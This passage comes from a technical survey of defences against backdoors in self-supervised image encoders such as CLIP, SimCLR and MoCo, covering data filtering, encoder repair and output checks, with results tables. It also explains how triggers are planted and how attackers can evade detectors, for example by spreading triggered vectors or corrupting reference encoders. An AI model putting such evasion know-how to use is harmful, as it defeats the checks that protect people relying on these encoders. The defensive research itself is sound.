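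Chen and colleagues' plots show the poisoned pictures as a distinguishable group even late in training, so their positions don't explain the failure. A likelier reason is that each poisoned picture effectively contains the target twice. The attack trains the encoder to give the trigger and the target object similar vectors, so either could put the picture in its cluster. Grad-CAM may then highlight the object instead of the trigger. Masking the trigger could also fail, because the object would keep the picture in its cluster. If a defence did find the right window, the paste test should give that window a very high score, because the trigger reliably moves other pictures.

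The choice of encoder may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained by MoCo v2, and Tejankar and colleagues had found far fewer poisoned images with that combination than with other encoders.

Among the other filters, SCAn identified the target category on CIFAR-10 but found at most 29% of the poisoned pictures there, and on ImageNet-100 it picked out the wrong category. Activation clustering failed on CIFAR-10. Training a new encoder to imitate the backdoored one on trusted pictures reduced the ASR to below 1% but also greatly reduced accuracy. Restricting the random crops to at least 80% of the picture cut the ASR from 82.3% to 0.5%, but accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%.

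### The case for filtering patches anyway

Tejankar and colleagues justify their focus on patches by arguing that they are more practical for an attacker. Someone can print a coloured square and stick it on a real object, and any camera pointed at the object will record the trigger. With CTRL or INACTIVE, the attacker has to edit the image file before it reaches the encoder. That rules out many attacks on robots or security cameras, but not on services that accept uploaded pictures. The experiments with PatchSearch and PoisonCAM used digitally pasted squares, so they did not test the claimed advantage of patches on physical objects.

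Filters can also be combined with changes to training. PatchSearch and i-CutMix together left a lower ASR than either did alone. Blurring, which many training programs already include, nearly disabled CTRL on CIFAR-10. Noisy Alignment is the hardest attack to stop this way. Its trigger is a patch that someone could print, the published filter missed half of the poisoned images, and the change to cropping that stopped the attack made the encoder much worse. Chen and colleagues don't report testing i-CutMix, which might weaken the attack with less damage to the encoder.

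There seems to be no published test of PoisonCAM on triggers other than patches. Qian and colleagues used only Saha and colleagues' coloured squares in their experiments, and the papers on CTRL, INACTIVE, Noisy Alignment and DIFT don't list PoisonCAM among the defences tested. Its performance against Noisy Alignment, which uses a patch but builds the poisoned images differently, is also unknown. The code for CTRL and Noisy Alignment is public, so other researchers could test PoisonCAM against both once they have a working version of it.

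## Repairing the encoder itself

Someone who has only the downloaded encoder can't filter its training images but can still change its weights. The simplest repair is to fine-tune it on clean images, which weakens a backdoor but doesn't reliably remove it. Researchers have also tried copying the encoder into a fresh network, reconstructing the trigger and training the encoder to ignore it, and switching off the parts of the network that react to the trigger.

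### Copying the encoder on clean images

Saha and colleagues defend against backdoors by distillation, training a new network (the student) to imitate the backdoored encoder (the teacher). They use only clean images, so the student should never learn to respond to the trigger. Tejankar and colleagues compared this defence with PatchSearch.

They used CompRess, a distillation method for encoders without categories. The program picks a random set of anchor images and measures how similar a training image's vector is to the vector of each anchor. It converts these similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, once using the teacher's vector for the image (*p*) and once using the student's (*q*). The student minimises the difference between the two:

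$$\text{loss} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The loss is zero when the student places the image among the anchors exactly as the teacher does. The anchors' vectors always come from the teacher.

Saha and colleagues tested the repair on MoCo v2 encoders with a 1% poison rate, using three amounts of clean data from ImageNet-100:

| Clean images used | Clean accuracy (%) | Patched accuracy (%) | False positives without trigger | False positives with trigger |
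|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 50.1 | 31.8 | 26.2 | 1,683.2 |
| 25% (about 32,000) | 44.6 | 42.0 | 34.5 | 37.9 |
| 10% (about 12,700) | 38.3 | 35.7 | 40.5 | 44.8 |
| 5% (about 6,300) | 32.1 | 29.4 | 41.0 | 53.7 |

Repairing the encoder with a quarter of the dataset practically removed the backdoor, as the trigger then added only about three false positives. With 5% of the images, the repaired encoder was less accurate on patched images than the backdoored one had been, but its errors were no longer skewed towards the attacker's target.

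Saha and colleagues tested the repair only at this poison rate and with this training method. They expected it to work at lower rates too, because the attack is weaker there.

### MIMIC and what the student should copy

Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, tried to make distillation work with much less clean data. In their method, MIMIC, the student has the same architecture as the teacher but starts with random weights, so it has no backdoor at first. Two of the three terms in its loss are the cosine distance between the student's and teacher's vectors for the same image and an ordinary view-matching loss.

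The third term penalises differences between the teacher's and the student's maps of where each layer responds most. The program makes each map by adding up the strength of the layer's activations at each position in the picture.

The third term was essential. Without it, a student trained on clean images still had an ASR of 69% in a test with traffic signs. This casts doubt on the reasoning behind Saha and colleagues' repair. A student can evidently learn some of the teacher's response to a trigger from clean images, perhaps because they contain shapes similar to the plain white square used in these tests. CompRess may pass on less of it because its student copies each image's similarities to other images, not the vectors themselves.

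MIMIC doesn't give every layer the same weight in the third term. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Z*) is what remains of it once *Z* is known. For each layer *l*, a small extra network estimates the mutual information *m*ₗ between the layer's output and the encoder's final vector on clean images. The layer's weight is then

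$$\beta_l = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \frac{m_l - \bar{m}}{\sigma}$$

where *m̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all layers, and the two α values are constants. The student therefore copies most closely the layers that share the most information with the final vector.

The mutual information rose from layer to layer for clean pictures but stayed close to zero for triggered ones. Han and colleagues conclude that the encoder's useful knowledge lies mostly in its last layers, and they offer a proof that the information must rise with depth. But the proof assumes only that each layer works from the output of the one before, so it applies to triggered pictures too and can't show where the backdoor is. The values for triggered pictures may be low simply because the encoder gives them all nearly the same vector, which contains little information. The weighting seems to help in practice,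 since the ASR rose when they left it out.

### What MIMIC achieved with 2,000 images

Han and colleagues tested MIMIC on small ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR10 or STL10, each with three downstream classifiers. They used the *BadEncoder* attack and Saha and colleagues' poisoning attack, both with a 10×10 white square as the trigger. Every defence received the same 2,000 clean images, equal to 4% of CIFAR10. The table gives averages in percent for MIMIC and four of the seven other defences:

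| Defence | Accuracy, *BadEncoder* | ASR, *BadEncoder* | Accuracy, poisoning | ASR, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 97.7 | 72.9 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.2 | 17.5 | 70.4 | 16.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 69.6 | 21.0 | 70.4 | 20.5 |
| Unlearning a trigger found by DECREE | 68.7 | 78.1 | 65.9 | 14.7 |
| MEDIC, an earlier cloning method | 65.8 | 14.0 | 66.3 | 10.6 |
| MIMIC | 76.8 | 8.1 | 74.5 | 9.8 |

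Much of the remaining attack success rate (ASR) probably doesn't come from the backdoor. The ASR appears to include triggered images whose true class is the target class, and most of the classifiers had ten classes, so even a clean encoder would have a rate of around 10%.

The average accuracy is a little misleading because, after the *BadEncoder* attack, MIMIC improved the two classifiers for house numbers by about seven points each, but the other four lost between two and four points. These losses are still much smaller than the 18 points that Saha and colleagues lost with 5% of ImageNet-100. The easier datasets may explain part of the difference, since Han and colleagues didn't test MIMIC on ImageNet.

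A user who doesn't know whether an encoder has a backdoor also needs to know what the repair does to a clean one. Han and colleagues report accuracies for three clean encoders after applying MIMIC, but all three match the results they report for backdoored encoders to the second decimal. They may have copied the figures by mistake, so MIMIC's effect on clean encoders is uncertain.

MIMIC still reduced the ASR when a quarter of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. Han and colleagues also designed an attack to evade MIMIC by making the mutual information similar for clean and triggered images. This attack had an ASR of only 33.3% before the repair and 11.9% afterwards.

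### DECREE's search for a trigger

Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses on supervised classifiers, searches for a small pattern that has the same effect as the attacker's trigger. A user could build a classifier on a suspect encoder and scan that, but the scan is likely to work only if the attacker's target is one of the classifier's classes. Feng and colleagues tested this on an encoder whose backdoor targeted a digit. Neural Cleanse gave a digit classifier built on that encoder an anomaly score of 2.18, above its threshold of 2, but object and traffic sign classifiers built on the same encoder scored 1.23 and 1.49.

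DECREE, a detector by Feng and colleagues, scans the encoder directly. It relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder tends to give all triggered pictures almost the same vector. Feng and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of 1,024 CIFAR10 pictures. Adding the trigger to every picture raised it from 0.22 to 0.29 with a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 with a backdoored one.

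DECREE starts with a random pattern and a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. It applies the pattern to a batch of pictures and runs them through the encoder. It then adjusts the pattern and the mask to make the average similarity between the encoder's outputs at least 0.99 while replacing as little of the pictures as possible. The final pattern doesn't have to look like the real trigger. If the final mask is less than 10% of the largest possible size, DECREE classifies the encoder as backdoored. With a clean encoder, the pattern usually has to replace much more of the picture.

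Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 333 of which had a backdoor. It detected 330 of these and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders with backdoors planted through captions. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. DECREE worked about as well with 50 pictures as with 1,000, and pictures from STL10 worked for checking encoders trained on CIFAR10.

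The test set contained unusually strong attacks, since Feng and colleagues included *BadEncoder* attacks only if their ASR was at least 99%. DECREE missed Saha and colleagues' patch attack and CTRL's ripple, and in both cases the pattern it reconstructed had a relative size of about 0.23. Feng and colleagues attribute the first failure to the attack's ASR, which was below 10%, and the second to DECREE's assumption that the trigger is a patch. DECREE did detect CorruptEncoder, a stronger poisoning attack that uses a patch, and the reconstructed pattern had a relative size of about 0.08.

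An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to spread out the vectors of triggered pictures. When Feng and colleagues did this, the pattern's size rose to 0.14, enough to avoid detection, but the ASR fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. They concluded that evading DECREE with a high ASR would be difficult. INACTIVE and BadVision have since evaded it with success rates close to 100%. DECREE is still used to test new attacks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, re-implements it with the same thresholds of 0.99 and 10%.

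DECREE is a detection method, but its pattern could also be used in place of the real trigger to repair an encoder. Han and colleagues pasted the pattern on clean pictures and trained the encoder to give each picture a similar vector with and without it. Against *BadEncoder*, which DECREE detects easily, the ASR was still 78.1% after this repair. Apparently, a pattern can be good enough to detect a backdoor but too different from the real trigger to remove it. The repair did better against the poisoning attack, with an ASR of 14.7%, but plain fine-tuning achieved 16.9%, so the pattern may have contributed little.

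### SSL-Cleanse, with one search per cluster

*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) is designed to detect and remove backdoors planted by the poisoning attacks that DECREE misses. The user needs the encoder and some unlabelled pictures, which don't have to come from the pretraining data. Like PatchSearch, SSL-Cleanse uses clusters in place of categories. It then searches for a trigger in each cluster, while PatchSearch cuts candidate triggers out of existing pictures.

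K-means needs to be told how many clusters to make, so SSL-Cleanse tries several numbers and gives each a silhouette score. For one picture, the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is the picture's average distance from the others in its cluster and *b* is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. The method averages the scores over all pictures and looks for the point where the curve of scores bends most. On ImageNet-100, this gave 20 clusters. After Zheng and colleagues smoothed the curve by averaging neighbouring scores, it gave 100, the true number of categories. They put the resulting gain in detection accuracy at 30%.

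For each cluster, SSL-Cleanse takes a picture *x* from inside it and a picture *y* from outside, and adjusts a trigger *t* to give *y* the same representation as *x*:

$$\text{loss} = -\cos\big(f(x),\, f(y \oplus t)\big) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(t)$$

The constant λ controls how strongly the search favours small triggers. SSL-Cleanse runs one version of the search that measures a trigger's size by the area it covers, which suits patches, and another that measures the total strength of the change, which suits faint ripples. If one cluster needs a much smaller trigger than the rest, that cluster is probably the target. SSL-Cleanse divides the distance between that trigger's size and the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances, and treats a result above 2 as suspicious.

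SSL-Cleanse uses two copies of the encoder and trains only one of them. It makes two views of a clean picture and, half the time, pastes a reconstructed trigger on the second view, leaving out triggers that belong to the picture's own cluster. It trains the one copy to give the second view the same vector that the unchanged copy gives the first, so a cat with the trigger should get the vector of an ordinary cat.

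### How well SSL-Cleanse worked

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 1,200 ResNet-18 encoders. Half were clean, and the rest were backdoored with either Saha and colleagues' patch attack or CTRL. SSL-Cleanse classified 81.3% of the encoders correctly. On ImageNet-100, it detected 239 of 300 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 46 of 300 clean ones. It detected CTRL more often than the patch attack.

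A false-alarm rate of 15% is a problem if backdoors are rare. If one encoder in a hundred had a backdoor, scanning 1,000 encoders would flag about 8 backdoored ones and about 150 clean ones.

The repair was more reliable than the detection. The table gives ranges over encoders trained with BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo v2:

| Dataset and attack | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
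| CIFAR-10, patch | 38.0–48.3 | 0.6–1.1 | 0.9–1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 60.5–81.8 | 1.2–2.0 | 0.6–1.4 |
| ImageNet-100, patch | 31.9–35.1 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.3–1.6 |
| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 35.7–45.1 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.7–1.9 |

The paper's abstract gives an average ASR of 0.3% after repair, which is the ImageNet-100 average. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.2%.

The repair also worked for other classifiers. For an encoder backdoored on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 36.6% to 1.8% on STL-10 and from 38.3% to 1.0% on traffic signs. But the repair needs the search to find a trigger to train against, and it would not have one for the roughly one-fifth of backdoored ImageNet-100 encoders that SSL-Cleanse missed.

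With a set of images 10% the size of the ImageNet-100 training set, detection took about 20 minutes on two GPUs and repair took about 7 minutes. Halving the data from 10% to 5% lowered detection accuracy for CTRL on BYOL encoders from 85% to 82% on ImageNet-100 and from 80% to 71% on CIFAR-10.

These results look much better than what Han and colleagues got by unlearning DECREE's pattern, but the two groups used different datasets and seem to measure the ASR differently. Zheng and colleagues also left out *BadEncoder* because they designed their method for attacks that poison the training data. A user who doesn't know how an encoder was attacked would need a method that works against both kinds of attack.

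### Switching off channels

Each channel in a convolutional layer produces one feature map. Pruning a channel sets its output to zero for every image, so pruning masks activations, whereas PoisonCAM masks pixels. Pruning changes the network permanently, and the user doesn't have to know where the trigger is or what it looks like.

Deciding which channels to remove is difficult. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean pictures, on the assumption that these are the ones responsible for the backdoor. When Li and colleagues tried the pruning step on CIFAR10, removing about 240 neurons eliminated CTRL's kind of backdoor from a supervised classifier with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In a contrastive encoder, they had to remove almost all the neurons, which fits the overlap they had found between triggered pictures and clean pictures of the target.

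*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) introduced a method that doesn't look at activations on clean pictures. A small trigger has to change the output of a backdoored network a great deal, so some channels should be unusually sensitive to changes in their input. The Lipschitz constant *L* of a channel *F* measures this sensitivity. It is the smallest number for which

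$$|F(x) - F(x')| \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs. The method calculates an upper bound on *L* from the weights alone. In each layer, it removes the channels whose bound exceeds

$$\mu + u\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the bounds in that layer. A smaller *u* removes more channels.

Li and colleagues applied this to a SimCLR encoder with a CTRL backdoor. With *u* at 2.4, the ASR was 14.3% and accuracy was 80.4%, about five points lower than before. Guessing among ten categories would give an ASR of about 10%, so little of the backdoor seems to have remained. The choice of *u* matters more here than in supervised learning, since values between 2.2 and 3.0 worked for the encoder, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 for a supervised classifier.

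Li and colleagues choose *u* by plotting accuracy against it and picking the value where the curve bends. Measuring accuracy requires labelled images, although the pruning itself needs no data. A user who has labels for a downstream task could presumably use those.

Pruning can also remove what is left of a backdoor after filtering. Li and colleagues deliberately used a poor setting for DBSCAN, so the retrained encoder still had an ASR of 43.8%. Pruning reduced it to 12.6% and lowered accuracy by about two points. Zhu and colleagues tried the same combination on harder datasets. The ASR was still 30% to 35% on CIFAR-100 and 19% to 28% on ImageNet-100, and accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 5 to 6 points lower than without a defence.

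### Repair before training ends

Zhu and colleagues, who presented DIFT at the 2026 AAAI conference, argue that repairing a finished encoder is the wrong approach. DIFT requires control over training, so it helps the organisation that makes the encoder but not someone who downloads it.

Their argument also suggests why further training on clean pictures often leaves a backdoor in place. A backdoored encoder already does well on clean pictures, so the loss is low and each training step changes the weights only slightly. Nothing pushes the encoder far enough to lose the backdoor. DIFT supplies that push when it spreads out the poisoned pictures it has found, using this loss:

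$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\sqrt{\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2$$

Here *v* stands for the vectors of the *n* poisoned pictures. The first term falls as the average distance between them increases. The second term stops the vectors from growing without limit, and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

Training methods such as MoCo and BYOL keep a second copy of the encoder, which would still contain the backdoor. DIFT overwrites this copy with the repaired weights and empties MoCo's queue of old vectors. It then resets the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and finishes the training.

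Spreading out the poisoned pictures might also work on an already trained encoder if the user could reconstruct the trigger and add it to pictures. Zhu and colleagues leave attacks that plant a backdoor after training, such as *BadEncoder*, to future work.

### What each method needs

The table lists the data and access each method requires, and the attacks on encoders it was tested against. Li and colleagues tested Lipschitz pruning, and the other methods were tested by their developers.

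| Method | Access needed | Clean data needed | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompRess distillation | Encoder's outputs | 5–25% of ImageNet-100, unlabelled | Saha and colleagues' patch attack |
| MIMIC | Weights and activations | About 2,000 pictures, unlabelled | *BadEncoder*, patch poisoning |
| DECREE (detection only) | Weights | 50–1,000 pictures, unlabelled | *BadEncoder*, caption poisoning; missed the patch attack and CTRL |
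| SSL-Cleanse | Weights | 5–10% of the training set's size, unlabelled | Patch poisoning, CTRL |
| Lipschitz pruning | Weights | None to prune, but labelled pictures to choose the threshold | CTRL |
| DIFT | Training data and control of training | Ten pictures per category, labelled | CTRL, patch poisoning, CorruptEncoder |

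## Checking an encoder's outputs without its training data

A customer of a cloud service can still check whether each vector fits its picture. A cat picture with the trigger still looks like a cat, but a backdoored encoder gives it the vector of, say, an aeroplane.

Three recent methods look for this mismatch. DeDe and DEFUSE turn the vector back into a picture and compare it with the original. The Platonic Representation Defense compares the vector with those that trusted encoders produce for the same picture. Tuo Chen is the first author of the papers on DEFUSE, the Platonic Representation Defense and Noisy Alignment, one of the attacks these two defences are meant to counter.

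### Rebuilding the picture with DeDe

Sizai Hou, Songze Li and Duanyi Yao presented *DeDe* at the 2025 CVPR conference. They train a decoder to reproduce a picture from the suspect encoder's vector for it. The vector contains too little detail for that, so the decoder also gets a few small tiles of the picture, as in a masked autoencoder. These usually cover 10% of the picture in training and 1% in use, which forces the decoder to rely on the vector. Given the vector of an aeroplane and a few tiles of a cat, it might produce a cat-coloured aeroplane or nonsense. DeDe flags the picture if the mean squared pixel error exceeds 1.5 times the average training error.

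The defender needs the encoder's outputs and some unlabelled images, which can come from another dataset. Up to about 1% of the images can be poisoned.

Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on sets of pictures, half of which carried the trigger. The AUC is the probability that a random triggered picture gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the results for a decoder trained on a different dataset, STL-10.

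| Attack | Triggered pictures caught (%) | Clean pictures flagged (%) | AUC | AUC, STL-10 decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadEncoder* | 93.1 | 6.9 | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| CTRL | 87.2 | 12.8 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| DRUPE | 97.6 | 2.4 | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| Poisoned captions | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP | 85.0 | 14.9 | 0.925 | 0.798 |

In every row, the first two figures add up to almost 100%, which happens when the threshold flags half of the pictures. That suits a test where half carry the trigger. A real defender doesn't know the share of triggered pictures, and the 1.5 rule could give quite different rates. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

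Hou and colleagues also adjusted DeDe for CTRL, whose vectors lie outside the normal range. They showed the decoder more of each picture and added the vectors of random noise images to its training. A defender who didn't know the attack would have no reason to make these changes.

In another test, DeDe filtered both a classifier's test images and its labelled training images, 1% of which were poisoned. The ASR fell from at least 95% to below 5% for four of the attacks and to 30.5% for BadCLIP, while accuracy changed by less than two points. The earlier detector ASSET left ASRs of 49% to 98%.

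### DEFUSE and its image generator

In *DEFUSE*, Chen and colleagues criticise DeDe's design on two grounds. The first is that the tiles reveal so much of the image that the decoder can reproduce the cat from them and ignore the vector. In a test on 32-pixel traffic signs, they reduced the trigger to 4 pixels. The reconstructions then closely resembled the originals and DeDe's AUC fell to 0.82, although the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

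Their second objection is that pixel error is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Two photographs of the same dog from different angles can differ at almost every pixel. On 150,000 captioned web pictures, they found that simple statistics such as contrast and texture explained about half of the variation in pixel error. A clean but busy picture could therefore look suspicious just because it is hard to reconstruct.

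DEFUSE replaces the decoder with Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step, normally guided by a text prompt. Chen and colleagues convert the suspect encoder's vector into four tokens that replace the prompt, then fine-tune the parts of the generator that process prompts. The generator's earlier training supplies a generative prior, or general knowledge of what natural pictures look like, and the vector determines what the picture should show.

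In theory, the defender wants the likelihood of the picture given its vector. Chen and colleagues found that they couldn't estimate this reliably, because the vector has lost most of the fine detail. They settle for checking that the two pictures show the same kind of thing. A trusted encoder φ, DINOv2 by default, gives both pictures a vector, and the score is

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\varphi(x),\ \varphi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

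where *f* is the suspect encoder and *G* the generator. DEFUSE flags pictures whose score is below a threshold, 0.1 by default. If the trigger makes the encoder represent a cat as a banana, the generator draws a banana, and DINOv2 gives the two pictures dissimilar vectors.

The method applies whether the attacker poisoned the data or controlled the whole training process, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target. But it assumes that the attack changes what the vector depicts enough for DINOv2 to detect the difference. The main tests used a banana and a lorikeet as targets, which look unlike most other categories. An attack that turned one breed of dog into a similar breed would probably be harder to detect.

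The tests covered seven attacks on two kinds of encoder, OpenAI's CLIP and a ResNet-18 trained with SimSiam. The table gives the results on ImageNet pictures. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here.

| Attack | Encoder | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | AUPRC, DEFUSE | AUPRC, DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | ResNet-18 | 85.2 | 81.0 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
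| CTRL | CLIP | 75.5 | 77.0 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| BLTO | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Poisoned captions | CLIP | 98.0 | 92.3 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| *BadEncoder* | ResNet-18 | 93.4 | 84.3 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| DRUPE | ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP | 92.2 | 83.2 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

On the poisoned captions, two other detectors did about as well as DEFUSE. DBCL, which looks for unusual local density among the vectors, also scored 0.96, and DECREE scored 0.95. DBCL did much worse on the other attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a property that backdoors in purely visual encoders lack.

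DEFUSE's AUC for the poisoned captions was 0.997 when it compared the pictures through DINOv2, but 0.74 when it used pixel error as the score. The generator, fine-tuned only on ImageNet pictures, also worked on X-rays, skin photographs and aerial images, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98.

DeDe did far worse here than in its developers' tests. Chen and colleagues attribute this to image size. They used 224×224-pixel images and say the original tests used 64×64. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues used 224-pixel images for CLIP and reported perfect detection of poisoned captions. AUC and AUPRC are different measures, but a perfect detector scores 1 on both, and DeDe scored 0.59 in Chen and colleagues' test.

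### Comparing the vector with other encoders

The third method leaves the picture unchanged and relies on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large encoders trained separately come to place the same pictures close together because they all represent the same world. Chen and colleagues tested this in *The Platonic Defense* by comparing each picture's ten nearest neighbours across eight models, including DINOv2 and CLIP. The neighbours overlapped substantially between trained encoders, but hardly at all between models of the same design with random weights. If a suspect encoder places a picture among aeroplanes and the others place it among cats, the suspect encoder has probably been tampered with.

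The vectors have different lengths and coordinates, so a direct comparison is impossible. Small networks first convert them to a common length, and a transformer then processes them together. It produces one new vector, *h*ₛ, for the suspect encoder and one, *h*ₖ, for each of the *K* trusted reference encoders. The energy *E* measures how badly they fit together:

$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

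The constants α > 0 and β come from training. A high energy means that the suspect encoder disagrees with the references. The default references are DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, which, like CLIP, learns from captioned pictures.

Training requires clean pictures but no triggered ones. A matched example combines the suspect encoder's vector with the reference vectors of the same picture, while a mismatched example combines vectors of different pictures. There are four mismatched examples for every matched one, and the network learns to give matched examples a low energy and mismatched ones a high energy.

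### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy function, the average gap between mismatched and matched examples is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder's vectors and the references':

$$\text{average } E_{\text{mismatched}} - \text{average } E_{\text{matched}} \ \geq\ I(Z_s; Z_r)$$

The more information the references provide about the suspect encoder's vector, the larger the gap must be, so agreement between encoders is useful for detection.

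But the theorem doesn't cover triggered pictures. In a mismatched example, the suspect vector comes from a randomly chosen clean picture. A triggered picture's vector depends on the target the attacker chose. That target could resemble the picture, or the vector could lie where no clean picture's vector does. The paper uses mismatched pairs as a stand-in for backdoored ones without proving that the two behave alike.

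A second result is meant to turn the average gap into a guarantee for individual pictures. If γ is the gap and κ measures how widely the energies spread, the AUC for telling mismatched from matched examples is at least

$$1 - 2e^{-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2}$$

The only general value the paper gives for κ is half the range of possible energies. Since the gap γ can't exceed the full range, γ/κ is at most 2. The lower bound on AUC is then at most −0.21, which is useless because even guessing gives 0.5. A tighter version in the appendix guarantees at most 0.63 with the same κ. The result becomes useful only if the energies are much less spread out, which only measurements can show.

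### Correcting a suspect vector

A detector can identify a wrong vector without identifying the right one. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this by adjusting the vectors of triggered pictures until DeDe's decoder reproduced the pictures better. Against *BadEncoder*, strong adjustments reduced the ASR to zero, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at or below 0.2% on triggered pictures and fell sharply on clean ones.

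The reference encoders provide the missing information. Chen and colleagues add random noise to the suspect encoder's vectors for clean pictures, then train a second network, the denoiser, to recover each original vector from the noisy one and the references. The difference between the denoiser's output and the noisy vector points towards vectors that fit the references better. The program corrects a vector by moving it in these directions in 20 steps.

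The main test used a DINO encoder on ImageNet-1K, the full ImageNet, with a linear probe. The table gives the AUC of the energy score and the ASR after the denoiser had corrected the vectors:

| Attack | AUC | ASR after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| CorruptEncoder | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| CTRL | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| BLTO | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.95 | 18.2 |
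| *BadEncoder* | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| DRUPE | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.94 | 3.4 |

Without a defence, the ASR averaged 99.2% and accuracy on triggered pictures was 0.6%. Correction raised that accuracy to 66.5%. Accuracy on clean pictures was 77.5%, slightly higher than without the defence. For two attacks on CLIP, the ASR fell to zero and accuracy on triggered pictures averaged 54.8%.

The attacks that are hardest to detect aren't the hardest to correct. *BadEncoder* had one of the two lowest AUCs, yet correction almost eliminated it. Noisy Alignment was easier to detect but still had an ASR of 18.2% after correction. In a separate test, training one network for both detection and correction reduced this to 4.2%. BLTO's AUC may be low because its trigger also fools many clean encoders, possibly including the references.

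The Platonic defence wasn't the best detector in its own comparison. Two earlier methods, Decomp and Beatrix, had average AUCs of 0.99 and 0.97 on the same seven attacks, compared with 0.78 for DeDe. On the CLIP attacks, DetectCLIP scored 1.00 and the Platonic defence about 0.95. The Platonic defence was better at correcting vectors. Decomp left an average ASR of 99.3%, and ZIP, which purifies the picture before it reaches the encoder, left 71.5%. DeDe left 33.8% and reduced clean accuracy to 29.6%, but its developers didn't design it to correct vectors.

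The backdoors in these tests were unusually strong. Chen and colleagues planted them by training finished encoders further on small poisoned sets, even for attacks that normally poison the pretraining data. A weaker backdoor might move the vectors less and be harder to notice. In the tests of DEFUSE, Saha and colleagues' patch had an attack success rate of only 51.2%, and one of DEFUSE's two lowest scores was for that patch.

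### When the references share the backdoor

DEFUSE and the Platonic defence both depend on encoders that the defender trusts. DINOv2, SigLIP2 and CLIP learned from huge numbers of web pictures, the kind of data an attacker can poison. Suppose the suspect encoder and DINOv2 were trained on the same triggered pictures, and both learned to represent a cat with the trigger as a banana. DEFUSE's generator would draw a banana, DINOv2 would represent both the triggered cat and the drawing as bananas, and the score would be high. The Platonic defence would also measure agreement between the encoders. DeDe doesn't have this weakness, because it uses no other pretrained encoder.

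Chen and colleagues tested something close to this by assuming an attacker who has access to the reference encoders and can corrupt some of them too. They used four references, adding AIMv2 and VLM2Vec to the usual two:

| Corrupted references | Accuracy on triggered pictures (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| AIMv2 | 59.6 | 0.0 |
| VLM2Vec | 59.9 | 0.0 |
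| SigLIP2 | 32.4 | 25.7 |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.1 | 70.3 |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 34.3 | 3.9 |
| All four | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The denoiser relies heavily on SigLIP2, so corrupting that encoder alone did more harm than corrupting the other three together. The denoiser evidently doesn't go by the majority, so adding references gives less protection than one would expect from their number. An attacker would do best to corrupt SigLIP2 and DINOv2, the only two references in the default set-up.

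It is unclear whether one set of poisoned pictures could corrupt several encoders in practice. The success of poisoning varies a great deal with the training method, and DINOv2 learns from pictures alone while SigLIP2 learns from pictures with captions. A photograph of the target with the trigger and an accurate caption could affect both, but the poisoned pictures would have to get through each developer's filtering.

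A defender who trusts the reference encoders could often use them in place of the suspect one when building a new classifier. The defence makes more sense for someone who already has systems built on the suspect encoder's vectors, or who needs abilities that the trusted encoders lack.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

About half the pictures in the main DEFUSE test seem to have carried the trigger. If so, DEFUSE's recall and precision imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of clean pictures in the poisoned-caption test and 14% to 23% in the others. On the medical and aerial pictures, Chen and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 2% to 17%.

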